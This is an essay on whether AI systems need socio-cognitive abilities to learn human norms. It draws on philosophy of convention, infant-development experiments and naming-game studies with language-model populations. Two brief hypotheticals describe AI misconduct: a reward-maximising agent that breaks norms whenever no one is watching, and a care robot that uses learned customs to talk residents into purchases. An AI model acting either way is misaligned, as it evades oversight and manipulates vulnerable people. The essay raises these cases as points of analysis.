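# Whether AI Systems Need Social Cognition to Learn Human Culture Safely and Follow Human Norms

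## The question and the terms it uses

A child or a new employee learns most of a group's customs without reading them anywhere, by watching others and noticing what meets with approval or disapproval. Developmental psychologists credit much of this learning to socio-cognitive abilities, the abilities people use to understand and learn from others, such as sharing attention to an object, taking another's perspective, reading intentions, and imitating. AI systems now work among people too, and researchers disagree about whether these systems need similar abilities to learn human customs. They also disagree about whether learning those customs makes a system safe.

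*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a care home. A new member of staff has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how the residents line up for snacks. We could add an armchair that everyone leaves empty all morning for a resident who comes down at noon. None of this is written down. We expect the new employee to work it out fairly quickly from what the others do and from their corrections, and soon to start correcting people too. A care robot on its first day faces the same task. It is physically able to park in front of the television, so it cannot learn what the home permits by finding out what is physically possible. The robot is a newcomer, meaning an agent that enters a group whose existing norms it does not know.

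### Culture, convention, norm and sanction

The robot has to learn a small piece of a culture, meaning the practices, symbols, norms and knowledge that a group passes on by social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines culture as information that passes between individuals and groups through behaviour rather than through genes. By this definition, a technique for throwing spears and the rule about the armchair are both part of a culture.

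Philosophers who write about conventions mostly start from David Lewis, who analysed them in 1969 using game theory. The note *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view, but departs from it by arguing that a single person can have conventions with past and future selves. Lewis's standard example is driving on the right. Two approaching drivers each get a payoff of 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. Both driving on the right and both driving on the left are stable outcomes, because a driver who switches alone does worse. The payoffs are the same in both, so they don't determine which one the drivers settle on.

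*Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the full definition for a group whose members repeatedly face the same situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each must also prefer that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that each would have preferred all to follow if at least all but one did. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

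Critics have objected to almost every clause. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion holds that theirs is the only possible language. They surely still speak by convention, although they know of no alternative. Wayne Davis pointed out that fashions in dress solve no coordination problem, since we do not usually care what other people wear. The common-knowledge clause causes a further problem in a debate about machines. It makes reasoning about other minds part of the definition, so an agent without such reasoning could not take part in a convention, and the definition would settle whether the agent needs social cognition before anyone ran an experiment. A looser definition avoids this by treating a convention as a regular behaviour that people follow because others do, where another behaviour could have served as well. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative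 artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that people reproduce a conventional pattern because of the weight of precedent.

A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, upheld by sanctions. A sanction is any response that discourages a behaviour, from a frown or a silence to exclusion or punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes social norms from conventions on the grounds that following a convention serves one's immediate interest once others follow it, while following a social norm almost never does. Where everyone drives on the right, a driver who swerves to the left is in danger whether or not anybody disapproves, but a thief who is never caught benefits from the theft. A rule to drive on the left would have worked equally well, whereas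 a rule permitting theft would not have worked as well as one forbidding it, even if, as David Hume argued, what counts as property rests partly on convention.

Wearing black at a funeral is both a convention and a norm. It is a convention in the loose sense because another colour could serve the same purpose, as white does in some countries. It is also a norm because the only consequences for a guest who arrives in yellow are what the other mourners think and do. Lewis expected this kind of overlap because, once a convention prevails, people know that others expect and prefer them to conform, and they tend to reproach those who do not. Margaret Gilbert replied that such reproach is not necessary, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without ever enforcing it.

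Not every widespread behaviour is a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 analysis of what human norms would require of a robot, gives the example of an ice-cream stand by the sea in summer, where buying a cone and queuing for it are equally common but only queuing is a norm. On its account, a norm exists when enough members of a community follow an instruction and demand that others follow it. The paper disputes that sanctions belong in the definition, and on its account a community could in principle uphold a norm without ever having to sanction anybody. That is possible, but if people never respond in a way that shows the demand, a newcomer can only observe what others regularly do and can't tell from that which behaviours are norms.

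Still, it is often hard to learn a rule from a sanction. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people commonly sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawal, which don't show the offender which rule was at stake. The offender can't always infer the rule from its purpose either, because groups also enforce silly rules, which are norms whose content has no material benefit. Experimenters like to use invented silly rules because these are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

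### How machines learn, and what alignment means

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which means lowering the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). A model trained on many descriptions of funerals will give "black" a high probability after "the mourners wore", but how much knowledge of a norm this amounts to is disputed. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. After that the weights usually stay fixed, so in a new setting the model can learn only from the text it is given or from notes it keeps.

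A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and over many trials it adjusts its behavior to maximize the expected total reward. Li and colleagues write the newcomer's reward at each step as R = R_task − λω, where R_task is the reward for progress on the agent's own task, ω is 1 if the action drew a sanction and 0 if it did not, and λ is the amount a sanction subtracts. Someone has to write such a formula, which used to be the difficult part. Leibo and colleagues recall an example from 2016, a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set stray phones aside. A reward for a clean room doesn't include that distinction, and researchers expected such common sense to be very hard to specify. A robot that runs on a language model already has this common sense,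 and its owner can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning on language models after the first stage of training.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. It is usually pictured as one person with a goal and one machine that should serve it. Leibo and colleagues think this picture is misleading, because societies hold together without their members ever coming to share the same goals. In their view, societies do this through ways of settling conflicts, including a common sense of what is appropriate. In the care home, the resident who wants the football and the resident who wants quiet have no shared goal for a robot to find, but they do have a rule about the remote control.

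Value learning is one approach to alignment, in which the system infers what people value from evidence, so its designers do not have to program the values in. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals or rewards that would explain observed behaviour. A robot that observes staff lowering their voices every day after lunch, for example, might infer that they value the residents' sleep.

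### Founding a culture and entering one

In much AI research on culture, researchers put several artificial agents together and observe whether they settle on a shared signal or practice. They call it emergence when a convention arises from repeated interaction without anyone designing or teaching it. The agents in such a study create a culture, whereas the care robot enters one that already exists. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) drew this contrast and asked for more work on agents that enter an existing social world, which they thought closer to the situation of human infants. They called the two lines of research complementary.

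Creating a convention and learning an existing one have different criteria for success. When an island imports its first cars, drivers may settle on either side of the road, and each adjusts to the others until they agree. A tourist who rents a car there ten years later has to learn which side the islanders chose, and does all the adjusting alone. So a population of agents that reliably reaches its own convention has not shown that any member could learn another group's. Likewise, an agent that is excellent at learning existing practices may never start or improve one.

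### What "needed" and "safely" can mean

The claim that AI systems need social cognition has several versions. The strongest is that no possible learner could acquire human norms without social cognition, which a single system that did so would refute. A weaker version is that no practical method does without it at present, and evidence for this goes out of date as methods improve. The claim may also be only that socio-cognitive abilities help, for instance by letting a newcomer learn from fewer mistakes, in which case the question is how much they help.

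Authors do not always say which they mean. Kovač and colleagues write that agents meant to learn from people "are likely to require the same core competences" as humans. This is a stronger claim than that these competences would help, but it is not a proof that they are necessary, and they disclaim any suggestion that their own programme is sufficient. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* ties the need to the task of telling a norm from a desire. An observer can do this by asking what the person gave up to act and who benefited, which requires inferring the person's goals. Wynn and colleagues make a claim about present practice. They found that language models that only remembered earlier exchanges failed to pick up a group's hidden norm, and they conclude that such models need an added component for inferring norms. That component need not involve theory of mind, the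 attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

The claim that AI systems need social cognition also risks being true by definition. Suppose a model accurately predicts what an annoyed resident will do next, but nobody can find a separate mechanism in it for representing annoyance. If any system that succeeds counts as having social cognition, then social cognition is trivially necessary. The claim has content only if researchers can test for social cognition separately from the success it is meant to explain.

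"Safely" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the system does little harm while it learns, or that it is harmless once it has learned. Trial and error is a poor method by the first measure, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* rejects letting agents experiment on the people around them. An agent that learns prohibitions from sanctions has to wait until someone, possibly the agent itself, breaks one. The test that Li and colleagues built has a phase for each meaning. In the first, the newcomer has 200 steps in which it may make mistakes and see how simulated neighbours react. In the second, it must act on the beliefs it has formed in new episodes.

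An AI system can follow human norms without having learned them safely, or learn them safely without going on to follow them. One robot might break every rule of a home in its first week and never break one again. Another might watch politely for a month, learn the home's customs perfectly, and then use them to talk residents into purchases. Even a system that follows norms faithfully can do harm, because some norms are themselves harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms mentions those that discriminate against women and minorities.

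### Knowing, learning and following a norm

A language model can know a norm from its training text, such as that people queue for food or that guests at many funerals wear black. No text contains the armchair rule, so a model has to learn it another way. To separate knowing and learning a norm from obeying it, Li and colleagues include a condition in which they tell a model the hidden norm. If the model still breaks the norm, the problem is in acting on the rule rather than discovering it.

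Psychologists divide the human capacity to learn and follow norms in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition describes an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that has two mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism detects signs that a norm exists and infers its content. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and produces the motivation to comply and to punish those who do not. A machine could be good at acquiring norms without having anything like the execution mechanism.

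An agent could also follow norms only to avoid sanctions. If it maximises R_task − λω, it will take a forbidden short cut whenever the gain exceeds λ. In a real home, somebody has to notice a violation to sanction it, so ω would be 0 in an empty room and the agent would have no reason to follow the norm there. Philosophers call this motivation instrumental, as opposed to the intrinsic motivation of someone who keeps a rule for its own sake. People often do keep to norms when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. A 2026 paper on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws the same distinction between normative competence, the ability to read and predict sanctions, and normative compliance, principled adherence to a community's rules.

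### The main positions

Researchers who start from child development, such as Kovač and colleagues, expect that agents will need the abilities children use to enter a culture. Those who study emergence look to interaction among many artificial agents as the source of conventions. Leibo and colleagues model human conduct as pattern completion, the same operation a language model uses to continue a text. Their model suggests that a system trained to predict human behaviour already has the main thing it needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper argues that the essential skill is reading a community's sanctions at the moment of acting, because the community's norms shift too much for anyone to load them in advance. Advocates of value learning would have machines infer the goals and values behind what people do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* favours a hybrid,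 in which designers build in a starting set of norms and the agent extends it through instruction and observation. All of these proposals face the objection that a system may fully understand a norm and still have no reason to follow it.

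## The argument from child development

An infant faces a harder version of the care robot's problem. The infant is born into a household that already has a language, mealtimes and rules about what may go in the mouth, and nobody can explain these to a child who doesn't yet understand speech. By about age three, the child follows many of the household's customs and tells other people off for breaking them. Kovač and colleagues want AI researchers to study how children manage this and to use psychologists' findings as "signposts" for building artificial agents.

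Kovač and colleagues think that agents will probably need the same abilities because these are at the core of what people can do. They also expect a practical benefit, since a robot that could learn human values and moral norms could carry out its tasks within the limits those set. The same material could support a stronger argument, that no AI system could enter a human culture without these abilities, but Kovač and colleagues do not make it.

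### Adults who make learning easier

The argument from child development draws on the psychologists Lev Vygotsky, Jerome Bruner and Michael Tomasello, who all treat culture as shaping the mind as well as being produced by it. Vygotsky held that many higher mental functions appear first between people and later within one person, a change he called internalisation. For example, a child first learns to count aloud with an adult's guidance and later counts silently without help.

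Bruner studied the routines, which he called formats, through which children come to refer to things, ask for things and finally talk. In peek-a-boo, something always disappears and comes back, but the adult can hide a face or a toy, use a cloth or two hands, and wait a shorter or longer time. Because the outline never changes, the child knows what to expect and can attend to the variations. In the same way, a new member of staff at the care home knows what to expect from the snack queue and can attend to what varies.

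Bruner also described scaffolding, in which an adult does the parts of a task that are still too hard for the child and hands them back one at a time. When a child learns to build a pyramid from blocks, the adult first demonstrates to get the child's attention, then passes the child blocks to connect, then only makes suggestions, and then only confirms correct moves, until the child builds the pyramid alone. Formats and scaffolding both depend on an adult who keeps the routine steady and judges how much help to withdraw, so a robot with every ability of an infant might still learn slowly among people who had no time to teach it.

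### Sharing attention and understanding a point

Kovač and colleagues took most of the abilities on their list from the work of Tomasello, who has spent decades comparing children with great apes. The simplest ability is working out what someone else can see. Infants follow another person's gaze at about six months. Chimpanzees have a similar skill. In a 2001 experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee went for food only if a dominant one couldn't see it.

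Joint attention, which appears at about nine months, requires two people to attend to the same thing and each to be aware that they are attending to it together. Two commuters reading the same departure board are not jointly attending to it until they exchange a look about the delay. When researchers watched infants in free play with their mothers, the time the pairs spent in joint attention rose steadily between nine and twelve months.

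Tomasello thinks children can understand pointing because of joint attention. A pointing finger only gives a direction, and the same gesture can mean "look there", "fetch that" or "that's where you left it". Suppose you and I are looking for a ball and you point to a cupboard behind me. I can see for myself that it is a cupboard, so I infer that you intend me to think the ball is inside. Tomasello calls this a recursive inference, because it places my thought inside your intention.

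In a 2005 experiment by Tanya Behne and colleagues, an adult drew a child's attention to a toy, hid it in one of two boxes without letting the child see which, and then pointed to the box that held it. Children of 14 months could use the gesture to find the toy. A child who had merely learned that interesting things turn up where fingers point would also pass this test. The later study *Twelve-month-olds’ comprehension and production of pointing* makes that explanation somewhat less plausible. Twelve-month-olds mostly found the toy, and many also swapped roles and pointed to show the adult where it was. The infants who understood the gesture were mostly the ones who pointed themselves.

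### Copying the action or the result

Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which a learner copies what somebody did, from emulation, in which it only tries to bring about the same result. The difference matters for norms. If a carer knocks on a resident's open door before going in, a robot that emulates the carer will skip this courtesy, because the knock wasn't needed to enter the room.

Over the first year or so, children begin to consider what an adult was trying to do when they copy the adult. They complete actions that the adult tried and failed to complete, and they leave out actions that looked accidental. A well-known 2002 experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király seemed to show that they also consider the adult's reasons. An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. For some infants her hands were free, and for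 others she was holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the first group used their foreheads, but only 21% of the second did. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants in the second group thought the adult had used her forehead because her hands were occupied, a reason that didn't apply to them.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, thought the blanket might have distracted the infants. They first reproduced the original pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the adult when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when she was holding the blanket. For another group, the adult wore the blanket throughout the warm-up, kicking a ball to the child instead of throwing it, so that the infants could get used to the sight. If infants reason about what the adult was able to do, this group should have copied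 her no more often than the first blanket group, but 11 of 15 did. The researchers also tried to lower copying by placing red smiley faces beside an adult whose hands were free. This result was less conclusive, since 8 of 15 infants still copied her and the drop was not significant.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home and in day care. Nearly half used their foreheads after a delay, but it made no difference whether the adult's hands had been visible. The study did not exactly repeat the earlier work, because the adult gave no sign of being cold, and the children may not have understood why her hands were covered. Heimann and colleagues also review a rival explanation based on posture. Infants steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward,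 so their movement matches the adult's only when her hands are on the table too. When other researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean in without support, the difference disappeared. The forehead experiments are therefore poor evidence that one-year-olds weigh an adult's reasons, and the experiments with failed and accidental actions are better evidence that children read intentions early.

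Older children sometimes copy actions that are irrelevant to the goal of a demonstration, which is called overimitation. In a 2014 experiment by Claudio Tennie and colleagues, an adult made a useless movement before picking up some rice to pour, and four-year-olds repeated the useless movement along with the useful ones. Some psychologists think children do this to fit in with the group, but the explanation is unsettled. Whatever the motive, overimitation would help a newcomer learn silly rules. Silly rules and useless movements look alike to a newcomer, and a learner that discarded everything without a visible effect would discard both. However, a learner that overimitates also picks up other people's mistakes.

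Role reversal is another kind of copying. After an adult tickles a child's arm, the child may tickle the adult's arm in return. The child makes a different movement, aimed at a different arm, but takes the role the adult had in the game. *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees* (Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) compared 3- and 5-year-olds with chimpanzees on tasks that needed two different roles. In one task, as Kovač and colleagues describe it, one partner pushed a ball into an apparatus and the other put in a finger to redirect it, which released a marble for each of them. Both species learned to work together. When the partners switched roles, the children mastered the new role in fewer trials than they had needed for the old one, but the chimpanzees did not. Fletcher and colleagues infer that the children had formed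 a view of the whole activity, including both roles. A newcomer who can do this learns something about a partner's role while playing their own, such as how to serve someone from having been served.

### Norms and the group's point of view

Tomasello links these abilities to two steps in development. The first, at about nine months, is joint intentionality. The child comes to understand that it and a partner share a goal but have separate roles, so it thinks both as "we" and as "I". This understanding makes joint attention, pointing and role reversal possible.

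The second step, at about three years, is collective intentionality, in which "we" comes to mean a whole group and not just the two people present. Unlike an agreement between two playmates, which binds only them, a norm applies to anyone in the group, including somebody who joins late, and it doesn't depend on what any one person wants. To grasp a norm, then, a child has to take a point of view that isn't any particular person's. Tomasello thinks children learn to do this partly through disagreements in conversation, for instance when one parent says it is raining and the other says it isn't. The child learns that whether it is raining doesn't depend on either parent's opinion. Similarly, the child comes to think that there is a right way to play a game, regardless of how a particular player would like to play it.

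To find out when children think like this, psychologists watch whether they object when someone else breaks a rule. In *The sources of normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an adult teach two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a wrong move. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages objected more when the move was a mistake. The three-year-olds were more explicit, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", whereas the two-year-olds tended to give orders such as "No! Not in this hole!"

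Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, tested whether 3-year-olds know when a rule applies. The children objected when a character used an object for its real purpose after joining a pretend game, but not when she had not joined, so they were not simply attached to one way of handling the object.

*The emergence of human prosociality* argues that someone who follows a norm may only be avoiding sanctions, while an onlooker who enforces an arbitrary norm on others, with nothing at stake, seems to care about the group's ways for their own sake. Experiments on children's own conduct also suggest such a motive. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party, then let them hear someone recommend different ones. The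 children gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described the alternative as what people do at tea parties than when the speaker called it a personal favourite. This happened even when the speaker was another child, so the children were probably not just obeying adults.

It is less clear how far the results about protest extend to ordinary life. Puppets are easy to correct, but when an adult did something wrong in front of 46 children aged three to six in *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, only 16 protested. Of the 30 who said nothing, 17 looked uneasy or angry, so some children noticed the wrong but stayed silent. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much the method can tell us about early understanding of norms. The rules in these experiments are constitutive, meaning that they define the game. Someone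 who moves a bishop straight ahead, for example, is no longer playing chess. A child could understand rules of this kind without understanding why it is wrong to push in a queue.

### The argument in premises

With the evidence in place, the reconstructed argument runs as follows.

1. Human children enter an existing culture by means of these socio-cognitive abilities.
2. An AI system that works among people has the same task.
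3. The same task calls for the same abilities.

The conclusion is that AI systems need these abilities. It covers every possible system only if the first premise means that children could not enter a culture in any other way, and the third holds for every possible learner. Some psychologists assert something close to this strong form of the first premise. According to *Early Social Cognition in Three* (2016), to become functioning members of a group, children must be able to imitate intentional actions, find and direct other people's attention, form joint goals and use the group's symbols. They must be born with these skills or able to construct them early in life.

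In support of the third premise, Kovač and colleagues argue that people are not just complicated objects. An agent can walk on a surface if it is flat, but whether it can get help from a person depends on what that person knows, wants and feels, and on whether it asks politely. They therefore think that training an agent to deal with people will most likely take very different methods from training it to move objects. This supports the claim that social tasks need something special, but not that it must be what children have. Kovač and colleagues themselves allow that a system might succeed by another route.

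### What apes can and cannot do

Researchers cannot deprive children of joint attention to see whether they still learn their group's customs, so comparing humans with apes is the nearest thing to a controlled test of the first premise. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that the crucial difference between human thinking and that of other species is the ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions. If our closest relatives lack both this ability and cultures that build up over generations as ours do, that is some reason to think the two are connected.

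In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello had an adult stop taking part in the middle of a shared activity. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to bring the adult back in, but no chimpanzee did. However, they tested only three chimpanzees, all young, and paired them with a human rather than another chimpanzee. Fletcher's experiment somewhat narrowed the gap between children and chimpanzees, since it was the first to show chimpanzees coordinating complementary roles.

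Apes' failures to imitate can also be interpreted in more than one way. *The direct perception hypothesis* discusses a study in which chimpanzees saw trained companions use a new gesture to beg from humans but did not adopt it. The chimpanzees already had a begging gesture that worked and could see what their companions wanted, so they had little reason to attend to how their companions begged. Their failure to copy a gesture for getting food may not show how well chimpanzees would copy a social convention. However, some researchers have reported rational imitation in dogs and in chimpanzees raised among humans, which Beisert and colleagues take as a further sign that a simpler process is involved.

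Kovač and colleagues consider it an open question whether these abilities are uniquely human, and say the answer matters little for their purposes. That seems right for a research programme, since children may use joint attention to learn customs whether or not apes have it too. The answer matters more to the strong argument, because without a clear contrast between species, psychologists know that children develop these abilities as they enter a culture, but not that they would fail to enter it without them.

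### Heyes's objection

A deeper difficulty, raised by the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), is that children may get their special abilities from culture rather than bring them to it. She compares these abilities with reading, which is important and takes particular mental skills. Writing is too recent an invention for evolution to have given us an inborn reading mechanism, so children acquire the skills from people who have them. Heyes calls a mental process learned this way a cognitive gadget, and proposes that our explicit way of thinking about norms is one. Her main target is Sripada and Stich's model, which includes inborn mechanisms for acquiring and carrying out norms. Tomasello's theory is less open to this objection, because each of its two steps requires experience as well as maturation.

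Heyes argues that young children start to follow norms through the same processes by which they, and rats, learn anything else. A child who gets a hug for giving away a toy learns to give, much as it learns to reach because reaching gets it toys. After enough repetition, the action becomes pleasant in itself, so the child keeps doing it without a reward. Enforcement can begin just as simply, because people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child will be friendlier to someone who does the usual thing. Children start to think about what others expect only later, mostly in middle childhood. They build that capacity out of general reasoning and theory of mind, through conversation with people who already think in terms of norms.

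Heyes applies this to the puppet experiments. The child has just watched an adult move an object one way and is surprised when the puppet moves it another way. The child says words such as "no" and "must" because it has found that they change what people do. If Heyes is right, children should protest less when both actions are equally familiar, and children first rewarded for doing the opposite of what an adult did should later object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. A child who understood the rule would be little affected by either change. Nobody had run these tests when Heyes wrote.

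The control conditions are evidence against the simplest version of this reading. In the experiments by Rakoczy and colleagues and Wyman and colleagues, children protested more against the same movement in one context than in another, so the movement's novelty can't fully explain their protests. Heyes can reply that, on her account, children learn how often an action occurs in similar circumstances. They would then have to learn, from very little experience, to count whether someone has joined the game as part of the circumstances.

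Heyes also cites evidence that general learning plays a large part. When people hear that others agree with their judgement of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds much as it does to food or money. Children between 4 and 13 who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who prefers another, and some say this preference isn't allowed. They confuse what is common with what is required, which one wouldn't expect if they had a mechanism built to pick out norms. Other findings suggest that culture shapes the more reflective abilities. Children in China help those who have helped others from about age three, and children in Germany from about five. On Nguna, an island in Vanuatu, 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds failed a standard test of theory of mind that American children usually pass at four or five.

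Some of this evidence is weak. Heyes mentions that children who use many words like "must" and "should" tend to have parents who do, but shared genes could also explain this. A teenager who fails one test of theory of mind may still be able to tell what people think. Heyes presents the theory as a rival that still needs to be tested.

If Heyes is right, the first premise is only partly true. Adults would still use theory of mind and explicit reasoning to handle norms, but infants would begin to enter a culture without either. Designers would then have much less reason to build these abilities in from the start, since a system with good general learning and enough contact with people might acquire them. The system would still need to start with something. Heyes thinks evolution has given infants a strong interest in faces and voices and a sensitivity to other people's approval. The term −λω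 in the newcomer's reward is a crude substitute for that sensitivity to approval.

### An infant and a language model

The second premise is that AI systems have the same task as children. This is most plausible for an agent that begins with no knowledge of people and has to learn by acting among them, like some of those Kovač and colleagues train in their simulated rooms. It is much less plausible for a language model. In Tomasello's account, a child first shares attention, then understands pointing, then learns words as a further way of directing someone's attention, and only later learns from spoken instruction. A language model begins with words, and before it interacts with any particular group of people, it has processed a vast number of instructions, explanations, complaints and apologies by people who already belonged to some culture.

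An infant also has to discover that rules exist, by seeing one household in great detail, whereas a language model has read about the rules of thousands of groups and has to find out which of them apply where it is now. Children learn much of their own group's norms after infancy, when people can tell them a good deal in words. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that children from different societies begin to diverge in how generously they share at around seven to ten, long after joint attention is in place. For norms that people talk and write about, a language model may be more like a well-read foreigner than a baby.

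In other respects, children have the advantage. A correction can change a child permanently, whereas a model with fixed weights has to keep it in its context or notes. Adults slow down, repeat themselves and forgive mistakes for a child, but the staff of a busy care home may not do that for a machine. Children also seem to want to belong. *Young children enforce social norms* (2012) attributes children's enforcement of norms to their growing identification with their group, and learning to predict text does not guarantee that a model will develop an equivalent.

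Whether a machine faces the same task as a child depends partly on the norm and partly on how people teach it. A model can learn from text that mourners often wear black, without joint attention, but no text mentions the empty armchair. If a nurse tells the robot that the chair is for a resident who comes down at noon, the robot needs little more than language. If she looks at the chair, then at the robot, and shakes her head, the robot has to work out what she means, as the 14-month-olds did with the two boxes.

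## Conventions that emerge among artificial agents

Children learn customs, such as leaving the armchair empty, from people who already follow them. The study of child development explains little about how a custom starts. Researchers who study emergence have an account of how customs start, why they last, and what overturns them. In its simplest form, this account assumes almost nothing about what the agents understand of one another.

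### Agreement without an agreement

Conventions can form without explicit agreement. Language can't have begun by agreement, and Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea by picturing a parliament of speechless elders resolving to call a cow a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts an older example from Hume, in which two men in a rowing boat fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything, because neither gets anywhere unless the other pulls in time with him.

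Lewis turned this suggestion into a theory of conventions as solutions to coordination problems, like that of the two drivers choosing a side of the road. Neither option is better in itself, so each person can only go by what they expect the others to do. If the rowers happened to pull slowly yesterday, a slow stroke is the obvious choice today, and each knows the other will see that too. A convention is a solution that sustains itself in this way. Lewis's rowers still think a good deal about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, his book gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, which he made part of his definition of convention.

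The naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in the 1990s, requires much less. In its minimal form, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A program picks two agents at random. One says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. The number of words grows at first, then the lists begin to overlap, and eventually only one word remains. The rules don't represent what other agents believe or want, and no agent sees the whole population.

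This is the best argument for the emergence view. If agents this simple arrive at conventions, a theory can explain where conventions come from without joint attention or theory of mind. The theory also predicts that similar groups will settle on different customs, as groups of people do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data from more than 300 Indian villages where labourers farmed land in return for a share of the crop. Almost everyone in a village used the same shares, but villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings used different ones.

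Simple learners can also develop enforcement. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues let reinforcement learning algorithms set prices. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices depending on chance events in each run.

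### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the game. A typical population had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt gave the rules, the aim of collecting as many points as possible, and a record of the agent's last five interactions. The prompt did not mention a population, so no agent had a reason to aim for a consensus.

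Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached a convention within 15 rounds of play across the population, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose any of the 26 letters. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, but fast convergence doesn't seem to require the latest models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that converged was faster than the minimal naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. The slowest model took about half as many interactions, and the fastest about a twenty-eighth as many.

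The agents may not have needed much insight into their partners to form a convention. When Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 agents only two letters to choose from, Q and M, an agent that had just matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Following that policy doesn't require thinking about the partner's mind. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so these experiments can't rule out that the agents used some social knowledge. The minimal game is cleaner evidence that conventions can form without it.

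More surprisingly, all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on the letter M, even though an agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which over 10,000 trials was not significantly different from chance. The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against its partner's Q and then Q against its partner's M, played M next with probability 0.85. Without a bias, an agent with the opposite history would play Q with the same probability, but it did so with a probability of only 0.45. Small asymmetries like this build up because every agent that plays M gives its partners more experience of M.

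Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not detect it. The effect is less certain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

To study how conventions change, the researchers started with populations that all agreed on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. When the number of committed agents exceeded a threshold, called the critical mass, the whole population switched.

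| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In a comparable laboratory experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%. For the models, it ranged from 67%, a majority, to zero for Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q, which drifted to M on their own. The tipping point for machines therefore seems to depend on the model and on which convention is being challenged. The models' figures are rough, because each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

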